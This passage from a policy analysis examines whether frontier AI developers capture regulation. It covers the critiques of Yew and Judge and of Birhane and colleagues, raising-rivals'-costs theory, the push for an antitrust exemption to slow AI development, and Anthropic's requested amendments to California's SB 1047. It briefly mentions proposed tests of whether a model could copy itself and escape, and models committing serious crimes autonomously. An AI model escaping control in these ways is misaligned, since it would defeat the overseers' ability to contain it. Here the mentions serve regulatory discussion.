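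When discussing AI, the interviewees most often mentioned status. One said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and claim that the engineers who build AI understand it too well to be afraid of it. Another said that elected officials like to be close to a "cool tech CEO". But none of them suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance.

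A reputation for caution also gives a company status. An official who would ignore a request from a company that mocks safety concerns may grant the same request to one that publishes research on them. This is sensible if the second company wants what the public wants, but cultural capture and honest persuasion look alike to outsiders, and perhaps to the officials themselves. If officials never refuse a trusted company, there is reason to suspect capture, though the company could be right every time.

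### Safety research as a reason to wait

A careful developer earns trust partly through its safety research, but some critics think this research has become a tool against regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that technologies meant to protect the public can help a company avoid a law or change it. They build on the work of the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how the designers of file-sharing networks tried to get round copyright law. Wu distinguished this kind of avoidance from changing the law, which companies usually do by lobbying.

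Their examples of avoidance involve privacy. In 2021 Google asked the EU to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies in the AI Act. One of these, federated learning, trains a model on users' own devices so that the company never collects the raw data. Google argued that a company using such methods might be unable to show that it complied with the draft's dataset rules, or to give regulators direct access to the data. The final Act contains no explicit exemption for these technologies, so Google did not get everything it asked for on this point.

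Critics argue that developers make inconsistent claims about evaluations, the tests they run to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, which makes voluntary safety frameworks look sufficient. But when a government proposes binding rules, the companies say the science of testing is still too young. On this account, more research follows, often with industry money, and makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific while binding rules are delayed.

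Yew and Judge quote OpenAI, which told the US government in 2023 that the science of AI risk evaluation was "nascent" and urged it to help the science mature. They also quote Anthropic, which wrote in 2024 about California's SB 1047 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". They compare the strategy to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land so that a wildfire has nothing left to consume. In their analogy, voluntary commitments deal with issues that mandatory rules would otherwise have covered.

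Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that calls for more evidence can delay AI regulation. It describes a "deny and delay playbook" from the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which such calls held up regulation until long after it was needed. AI companies also do much of the research on AI, so they influence the evidence that regulators are asked to wait for. Tran and colleagues also call industry's appeals for evidence-based policy a potential delay tactic.

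The companies can reasonably reply that a test can be good enough for a developer to use in deciding when to take more care, but too crude to write into a statute that may take years to amend. That supports making the law flexible rather than delaying it, since a legislature could require testing now and let an agency update the tests.

Later events count partly against the critics. California's SB 53 shows that voluntary frameworks did not prevent all binding rules, and Amodei's June 2026 call for mandatory outside testing is hard to reconcile with a plan to delay regulation indefinitely. But nearly two years passed between Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 and that call, and if a stricter law could have passed in 2024, the public went without it during that time.

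Yew and Judge describe how companies can use safety technologies to weaken regulation, but they don't show that a company intended to weaken a rule or succeeded. Nor do they claim that the technologies don't work or that companies always misdescribe them. Companies could use almost any safety measure this way, so critics need a way to tell when a company has been wrongly accused. The most useful sign is probably that a company that publishes a safety framework also supports a law that would make the framework binding, without asking for weaker enforcement in return.

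### Patterns in the news and the comparison with tobacco

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to map the industry's tactics more systematically. Seven experts met every week for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. From these discussions and from earlier work on capture they drew up a list of 27 patterns, which fall into five groups:

- Four involve direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions.
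- Three involve conflicts of interest, such as officials who own shares in a company they oversee.
- Four involve pressure through the market, such as setting standards without other interested groups.
- Six involve evading the law, including breaking it, misreading it and retaliating against whistleblowers.
- Ten involve shaping research and public debate, such as funding academics or playing down risks.

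The researchers then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from 100 that the experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters articles covering the periods around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. To choose these, the researchers searched Google News, kept the Reuters articles with relevant words in the headline, picked out by hand the 181 that fitted their criteria, and sampled 75 of them.

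Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, some of the same patterns for 44 and entirely different ones for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any pattern they couldn't agree on. So much initial disagreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply, and another team might well get different totals.

The final count was 249 instances. All 25 hand-collected articles contained at least one pattern, as did 64 of the 75 from Reuters. The most common groups were shaping debate and evading the law. Seventeen articles described companies disregarding existing laws, and 14 described companies interpreting them in a self-serving way. The researchers also recorded the arguments that accompanied these tactics. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, complaints about red tape in 15, and appeals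 to competitiveness in 12. Appeals to the national interest were also common.

Much of this isn't regulatory capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A company that breaks copyright law, for example, has not weakened it. Birhane and colleagues reply, in effect, that repeated violations can put companies beyond the practical reach of regulators. That is a serious problem, but a government could fix it by enforcing the existing law, without the rewriting that a captured rule needs.

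The results also depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles but only 3% of those from Reuters, and people moving between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5%. These percentages don't measure how common lobbying is. Reporters write about conflict and scandal, and a company that corrects a technical mistake in a bill is unlikely to make the news. The coding scheme had no category for advice that improved a rule, so the study could not have found any.

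Birhane and colleagues call their work descriptive, say that it does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, and warn that their sample may be biased. They still urge policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency. They may be right, but a count of news articles can't establish that, because it doesn't show what any rule would have looked like without the companies' influence. The interviews don't show this either.

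The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that AI companies use techniques similar to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. Tobacco companies manipulated information, sought preemption and offered weaker policies in place of stronger ones. Drug companies have cultivated the agencies that approve their products and funded think tanks and patient groups. Oil companies have sponsored universities and sat on academic boards. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) had already compared large technology companies' influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on health research.

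Some resemblance was inevitable, since Birhane and colleagues based their list partly on studies of those three industries. Many of the techniques are also ordinary ones that hospitals, trade unions and environmental charities use, such as lobbying officials and paying for research. The comparison is more useful as a source of remedies. Birhane and colleagues borrow several from work on tobacco, including binding rules for contact between officials and industry and protection for academic research against industry influence.

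Tobacco companies became notorious for hiding what they knew about the harm their products did. Frontier developers have often publicised the dangers of theirs, although they choose which test results to release. Lawsuits in the 1990s, including one by the state of Minnesota, revealed how much the tobacco companies had known by forcing them to hand over millions of pages of internal documents. The researchers studying AI companies had no such files and relied on interviews, news reports and public statements. The closest public substitute is a company's letter to a legislator, compared with the versions of the bill from before and after the letter arrived.

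## The case that safety rules shield leading developers from competitors

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that the leading developers want safety rules because the rules would cost them little and their competitors a lot. This is closer to Stigler's theory than corrosive capture is.

In AI, the complaint spread quickly in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Cheddar reported that he proposed an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away". He also wanted independent audits and specific tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape. Senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency, including the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

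The heads of smaller AI companies were more critical. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts models for anyone to download, compared a licence to train models to a licence to write code, and said requiring one would concentrate power. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said that regulation always favours incumbents. Econlib, a free-market economics site, argued that OpenAI could keep its profits high more easily by having the government limit the number of competitors than by continuing to innovate. Altman replied that regulatory capture was bad and that the rules should exempt models below a threshold, because open-source models and small start-ups were important.

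Congress never created the agency, so nobody knows what a licence would have cost, how long it would have taken to get, or where the threshold would have been. The accusation depends on those details. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) also found that the 21 witnesses at this hearing and five others in the same series overwhelmingly represented technology companies, the industry the senators proposed to license.

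### How a rule can hurt some companies more than others

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might welcome a cost it also has to pay. A company that attacks a rival by cutting prices loses money until the rival gives up. If it raises the rival's costs instead, the rival has to charge more or sell less straight away, and the company can raise its own price. This is profitable whenever the company's price rises by more than its own cost per unit. In one American case, the owners of a small coal mine alleged that large companies and the miners' union had agreed to impose high wages across the industry. The large companies had machines, while small mines needed more labour for each ton of coal, so higher wages would raise the small mines' costs more.

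A safety rule can work the same way if complying costs every developer about the same. A hypothetical law might require each developer to keep a testing team and pay an outside auditor, at a fixed cost of $5 million a year. That would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 25% for a start-up with sales of $20 million, which may well close as a result.

But the large company has to pay $5 million too, and it gets the money back only by winning business from companies the rule drives out. If it makes 25 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it would need all of the start-up's customers to break even. The rule becomes a good investment for the large company if it drives out ten such start-ups, or one that would have grown into a serious competitor.

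The economist Bruce Yandle described the politics in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, also from 1983. Laws in the American South banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the legal shops had to close for the day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality.

In Yandle's account, the moral supporters mostly care that there is a rule, while the commercial supporters care about its details. In the late 1970s, for example, US regulators required new coal power plants to clean their exhaust even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and owners of high-sulphur coal mines wanted to stop their customers from switching to cleaner coal. A limit on pollution alone would have satisfied the environmentalists without helping the mine owners. This suggests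 looking for commercial motives in provisions that add little to safety. An AI licence that exempted every model already on sale would be suspicious, as would a licensing board that let existing licence holders vote on new applicants.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His bootleggers are the executives who would profit from regulatory barriers. The Baptists may still be right, and in AI the same person can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic's strategy of getting other companies to copy its safety practices works better if Anthropic is in the lead. Somebody who believes this has a sincere reason to want the company to stay ahead, so a legislator can't tell whether a proposal is self-serving by asking whether Amodei is sincere.

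### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In October 2023, two prominent AI researchers made the same accusation. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now invests in AI start-ups, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were stoking fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. Meta was giving away its own models at the time, so it also had money at stake.

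By 2025 the main target of this criticism was Anthropic. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then at the White House, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Jack Clark, whose post had prompted the attack, found it "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, and Amodei published a rebuttal (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei pointed out that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, reserves its main duties for developers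 with revenue above $500 million a year.

When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Such accusations followed, including in the Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon*, which said Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". In August Sacks attacked the idea of "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the US would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints.

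That last argument is different from the accusation of capture. A queue would also delay Anthropic's models, and a rule that hurt the whole American industry would be an odd way for an American company to protect its profits. Sacks could be right that such an agency would be a mistake and still be wrong about why Anthropic wants one.

### Who is left above the threshold

Many proposals for frontier models exempt start-ups. SB 1047, for instance, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A company with $20 million in revenue is unlikely to train one, so the invented example above doesn't fit these rules. Lawfare noted that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should spare smaller companies away from the frontier. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk systems had no such threshold and worried small companies, but Sacks would need evidence that Anthropic was behind it.

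A large exemption does little harm to a leading developer, however, because the companies it exempts are not yet rivals. The companies more likely to threaten it are just above the exemption threshold. Suppose a new company raises $1 billion and spends $150 million of it on training its first model. A compliance bill of $5 million is about 3% of the cost of training, a nuisance the company could survive. A delay could be much worse. If the company has to wait six months for approval, it has nothing to sell in the meantime, while an established developer in the same queue can keep selling last year's model. The charge that safety rules shield leading developers is therefore much stronger against licensing, or a government power to block releases, than against a duty to publish a safety framework.

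Developers of openly downloadable models have a different problem, because once people have copied a model, its developer can't switch it off, monitor its use or repair its safeguards. Anthropic or OpenAI could comply with a law requiring these things at some expense, because their customers reach the models through the companies' own servers. A developer that gives its models away might be unable to comply, even if it is as rich as Meta. This is the best version of Ng's and LeCun's objection. But this lack of control is also why open models worry some safety researchers, since nobody can recall a dangerous one. A rule that falls harder on open models may therefore reflect a real difference in risk.

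If the price of computation halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in six years, so a compute threshold would gradually cover companies with far less money. A threshold set in dollars would leave them exempt, even if their models were as capable as the ones that originally worried legislators. The outline for mandatory testing that Amodei published in June 2026 uses a compute threshold. Unless someone keeps raising it or adds a revenue test, it will reach later entrants that could not have afforded to cross it when the law passed.

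### Which companies should support a rule

If leading developers see safety rules as protection from competitors, the richest should be the keenest supporters, but mostly they haven't been. Most leading developers have opposed binding rules, including SB 1047, although Google and Meta could afford compliance more easily than almost anyone. OpenAI asked for preemption of state laws in March 2025. Two months later, Altman asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", in testimony that Fortune (2025) called worlds away from his 2023 appearance. Anthropic, however, was already asking Congress for regulation in 2023, when it was much smaller than OpenAI and had less to gain from shutting others out.

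The wish to hold back competitors could explain why OpenAI supported a licensing agency in May 2023 but not in 2025. A company with that motive will support a rule only while the barrier to its rivals is worth more to it than the burden on itself. In May 2023 OpenAI had the most popular chatbot and few serious competitors. By 2025 it had many, including Chinese companies that no American licence would stop, so OpenAI had less to gain from a licensing agency. This explanation is plausible, but the mood in Washington had also swung from worry about safety to worry about China, and a company that simply told senators what they wanted to hear would have changed its position in the same way. Because the theory can explain both support and opposition equally well, testing it requires some independent measure of how the rule would have affected the company's rivals.

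Companies can also want formal rules so that they at least know what they have to do before they can sell a model, a reason that has little to do with safety or rivals. In June 2026, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

So the charge is weak as a description of the industry. It deserves more attention when a leading company asks for a specific legal privilege, as one did later that year.

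### The request for an antitrust exemption

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, without considering their possible benefits. They judge most other cooperation by its overall effect on competition, an approach called the rule of reason. If several AI companies agreed to train or release models more slowly, a court might well see this as limiting output. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

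In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support. According to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Amodei wanted a narrow waiver to let competitors hold safety talks, and said that governments need only permit the talks. Altman agreed the next day that the industry needed to pace itself, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right.

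It is unclear how narrow the request was. The plan in Amodei's essay would require more than permission to talk, because the companies would eventually have to agree on limits. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Congress had been considering a narrower exemption. A July 2026 bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would have exempted only the sharing of threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Earlier that year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill while it was under negotiation (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

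Supporters point out that competition pushes companies to cut corners on safety, and that a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Lawfare argued that even the perceived threat of enforcement can deter cautious companies from cooperating, and suggested legal protection modelled on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. The companies could soon cite a real case, as four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI that September, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Neither the lawsuit itself nor similar public statements by several companies prove that they made such an agreement.

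Critics questioned the motives of the developers seeking an antitrust exemption. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Trump administration called the exemption bid "moat-digging", and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the bid a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

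Ferguson had reason to be wary of the combination. A group of companies that agrees to limit output has to catch members who cheat and keep newcomers from filling the gap. Outside inspectors would help it catch cheating, and a strict safety law would help it keep newcomers out. But a slowdown meant purely for safety also needs both, because it fails if one company secretly races ahead or a new one takes its place. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Supporters think preserving that advantage makes the plan realistic, while critics think it is the plan's purpose.

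Evidence of a company's motives is easier to find in what it does on its own. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay gives rivals time to catch up rather than shielding Anthropic from them, although six weeks is a modest sacrifice.

Antitrust experts have mostly sought a middle course. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), produced for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them about the question. Most rejected a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance, such as a letter from the Justice Department telling companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding among members by arguing that low bids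 led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that safety did not excuse the restraint on competition.

Guidance seems the better choice for now, since an agency can withdraw it if the companies start discussing prices or customers. A speed limit set by Congress, which Amodei asks for in his November essay, would need no private agreement. But antitrust law gives the public little protection if such a limit favours the companies that lobbied for it. In a 1961 case about railroads that campaigned for laws to hurt truckers, the Supreme Court held that companies may jointly seek legislation even when they mean to damage a competitor. Legislators therefore have to catch this kind of self-dealing themselves, in the wording of the bill.

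## California's SB 1047: what the developers asked for and what changed

Frontier developers' attempts to change SB 1047 are unusually well documented. Their letters became public, California published each version of the bill, and the governor explained his veto in writing. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Because the bill never became law, the letters could affect only its wording, its chances of passing and later bills.

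### What the bill required

In March 2024 the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and any other model likely to perform as well, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). By June a model also had to cost more than $100 million in computing power. No model then on the market qualified; the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) put the most advanced ones at about a tenth of the compute threshold.

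Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and adopt a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, not those that other people had downloaded. The framework had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack or from a model committing serious crimes on its own; or comparably grave harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

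A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance, accredited auditors and advised the attorney general about violations. Each year a senior executive would have had to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury. From 2028, a developer would have needed an accredited auditor's certificate before releasing a model. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident and could not have retaliated against employees who took evidence of violations to the attorney general. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity and plans of any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model.

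The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. The fine was up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The state could penalise a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. This power, known as pre-harm enforcement, became the main point of dispute between Wiener and Anthropic.

### What Anthropic asked for

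On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, where the bill was pending. Anthropic opposed the current text but promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes it listed. If the legislature made only some of them, Anthropic might or might not support the bill.

Anthropic agreed with much of the bill. It wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, that every frontier developer should have a safety framework and be honest about it, and that companies needed a reason to make their frameworks work. It called this the bill's "safety core" and wanted to remove most of the rest.

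Its largest request was that the state act before harm occurred only if a developer failed to adopt, publish or follow a framework, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. The developer would decide what the framework contained. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the framework's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, so a developer with a poor framework would be more likely to owe damages.

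Anthropic opposed detailed state standards because, it argued, nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own framework, and applying it to a first product launch had still exposed many ambiguities. It said state officials with no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong things. Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, which would have no purpose without detailed standards to enforce. Under its proposal, an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, could raise the compute threshold, which would exempt more models, but not lower it.

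Anthropic gave these reasons for its other requests:

- The checks on cloud customers duplicated federal requirements.
- A rule requiring developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices had nothing to do with catastrophes.
- The whistleblower section was broad enough to protect leaks unrelated to safety, and its contractor provisions might reach even food vendors.
- A 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with an incident, so developers should have 15 days.
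- The bill could achieve its aims without criminal penalties.
- Deleting a dangerous model would destroy a very expensive asset, when the developer could keep a few copies under high security.
- A training run can last months, so a developer can't describe every later test before starting one.
- A developer should not be liable for the authorised use of force by the US military.

Some of these requests had an obvious commercial benefit. The pricing section also barred unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct in deciding who got access to a model, so a company that sells access would benefit from its removal. But Anthropic also asked for more disclosure than the bill required. It wanted developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions, whereas the June text had them file copies with the new division. It asked, too, for a higher threshold before someone who fine-tuned (further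 trained) another company's model took on a developer's duties. A company hoping to burden smaller competitors would be unlikely to request that change.

The table compares the June text with the bill the California Legislature passed in August, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists more amendments on 3 July, so the version Anthropic responded to differed in places from the June text.

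| Anthropic's request | June text | Text passed in August | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against missing or ignored frameworks, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Fines for any violation | Fines on developers mostly limited to harm or imminent danger; injunctions for any violation | Partly met |
| Weigh a framework's quality when judging a developer's care | "Reasonable assurance", with no list of factors | "Reasonable care", with the framework's quality as one factor | Met |
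| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | New division under a five-member board | No division; an existing agency takes its main duties, under a nine-member board | Partly met |
| Remove the perjury clause | Annual certificate under penalty of perjury | Annual signed statement, no perjury clause | Met |
| Publish frameworks instead of filing them | Copy to the new division | Redacted copy to the public, full copy to the attorney general on request | Met |
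| Drop uniform pricing | Required | Not required | Met |
| Drop checks on cloud customers | Required | Required | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of a framework; leave out contractors | Protection for reports of any breach of the bill | Protection for reports of any breach, or of unreasonable risk from any AI model; lighter duties for contractors | Mostly refused |
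| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused |
| Cover fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Compute threshold only | Compute threshold and $10 million | Partly met |
| Secure dangerous models instead of deleting them | Deletion and shutdown listed as remedies | Neither listed, but courts may order any appropriate relief | Partly met |
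| Ask for less exact descriptions of tests | Specific, repeatable tests described before training | Procedure described before training; repeatable records of tests before release | Partly met |
| Exclude military operations and drop the catch-all clause on "other grave harms" | Catch-all clause, no military exclusion | Catch-all clause, no general military exclusion | Refused |

Of these 13 requests, the legislature met four, partly met five and wholly or mostly refused four. But changing who could face a fine, and when, mattered more than all the refused requests combined.

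### How much of the change was Anthropic's doing

Wiener announced the amendments on 15 August. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that he acknowledged many of them reflected concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry, and that some experts thought the changes undermined the bill.

Others had also asked for changes. In the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the sponsoring groups, credited start-ups and larger companies with the removal of uniform pricing. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning was meant to protect developers of open-source models. Some of the work had begun before Anthropic sent its letter. At a June hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Wiener accepted a first set of amendments from the Assembly privacy committee, and the committee's analysis recorded his commitment to keep working on the enforcement and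 whistleblower sections. So he might have softened enforcement that summer even without Anthropic's letter, although the version he chose resembles the company's proposal.

The August text was stricter than June's in several places. It required developers to publish their audit reports as well as their frameworks, both with redactions. It made the rules for auditors binding and allowed fines for auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important. It also moved the start of annual audits from 2028 to 2026. But it dropped the June requirement for an auditor's certificate before release, so auditors could still criticise a developer but could no longer delay its model.

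The August amendments to the bill narrowed the attorney general's power to seek fines but broadened the power to seek injunctions. According to the Assembly committee's summary of the June text, the attorney general could seek a fine for any violation, but could seek an injunction, damages or a shutdown order only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under the August text, most fines on developers required harm or an imminent threat, while the attorney general could seek an injunction against any violation. Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. The state could therefore still have asked a judge to stop the release of a dangerous model, but it could no longer have fined a developer for careless testing that caused no harm or imminent threat.

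The August text was weaker than Anthropic's proposal in one respect. Anthropic's letter said the state should pursue only a few kinds of companies before any harm occurred, including those that never published a framework. Under the August text, a court could order such a company to publish one, but the attorney general could collect the bill's main fine only if the failure had caused harm or created an imminent threat.

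### Fines before harm or liability after it

The argument over wording reflected a disagreement about how to make companies careful. Anthropic favored an approach it called deterrence. It argued that a developer that expects to pay for a catastrophe will use its knowledge of its models to find the most effective precautions, and can change its methods in a week, while an agency might need a year to revise its guidance.

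A catastrophe can cost more than the company responsible can pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It prevents $50 million of expected damage, so the public should want it. But a developer with only $5 billion can lose no more than that, whatever a court awards, so the safeguard saves it just $5 million in expected losses. Because that is less than the safeguard's cost, the developer has a financial reason to go without it.

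A fine could change this calculation. If the model cost $500 million to develop, the June text allowed a first fine of up to $50 million. With an even chance of getting caught, a developer that skipped the safeguard would expect to lose $25 million on top of the $5 million, so buying the safeguard would be cheaper. Liability also works slowly, since someone has to be harmed and then prove the cause. The Assembly committee quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

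All of this depends on the state being able to recognise a useful safeguard. If it fined companies for not buying a useless $20 million measure, it would waste their money and pull their safety staff away from better work. This was a serious worry in July 2024, because even the industry's oldest framework was less than a year old.

However, the June text was less rigid than this worry suggests. Developers had to "consider" the division's guidance but not necessarily follow it, and a judge would have decided whether a company had broken the law. A company that did not follow the guidance for good reasons would still have risked a lawsuit, but it would have had a defence.

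Anthropic's alternative also had a weakness. If each developer wrote its own framework and the state enforced only what was in it, a developer could make compliance easy by promising little. Anthropic acknowledged in August that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak practices. It relied on liability to prevent that, but liability is a weak deterrent for a company that can't pay damages. Fining developers for skipping tests that most of their competitors ran might have been a workable compromise. Under the August text, courts would have compared a developer's framework with those of similar companies, but mostly after something had gone wrong.

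### The letters of August

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain and did not ask Newsom to sign. Anthropic thought the cost of compliance looked manageable for companies like itself, and it doubted that Congress would act in time.

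Anthropic still worried that the Government Operations Agency might bring back detailed standards through its new power to write binding rules for auditors. The company called the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm "a vector for overreach", and repeated its complaints about cloud checks, whistleblowers and the 72-hour deadline.

The remark about immature science that Yew and Judge quote comes from this letter. In the next sentence, Anthropic argued that the immaturity was also a reason to push companies to invest in the science, and it listed that push among the bill's benefits. Anthropic thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. The letter is better evidence that Anthropic wanted a weaker law in 2024 than that it wanted no law.

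The same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that risks such as biological and nuclear weapons were national security matters for the federal government, which had the expertise. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that companies and engineers might leave California. OpenAI saw a role for the states in subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

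In its letter, OpenAI said it supported federal regulation and named three bills in Congress that it had backed. By its description, they would support a federal AI safety institute, give researchers access to computing power and train workers. None of that would have required OpenAI to test a model or publish a framework. OpenAI also cited the voluntary commitments that it and other companies had made to the White House. In effect, it was asking California to give up binding duties in favour of a federal law that Congress had not passed.

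Wiener replied within hours in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the problem but doubted that it would, noting that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. Companies could not avoid the bill by leaving the state, since it applied to anyone doing business there. He also said that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". That was nearly true, though OpenAI did object to giving state agencies responsibility for weapons risks. Unlike Anthropic, it proposed no amendments.

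Google and Meta had both sent Wiener objections in June. Meta was mainly concerned that liability for other people's misuse would discourage companies from releasing open models. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also building frontier models, publicly supported the bill.

Many people who worked for the developers disagreed with their employers. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta published a letter urging Newsom to sign the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and criticised its approach to safety, also supported it. The letter is evidence that some people who understood the technology wanted the law. But the signatories were a small, self-selected fraction of the workforce, and many of their colleagues may have disagreed with them.

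### The votes and the veto

The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August. Ghaffary (2024) reported a count of 41 to 9 that evening. Assembly members can add their votes afterwards, and FastDemocracy gives the final result as 48 to 16, with 15 not voting. The next day the Senate approved the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9.

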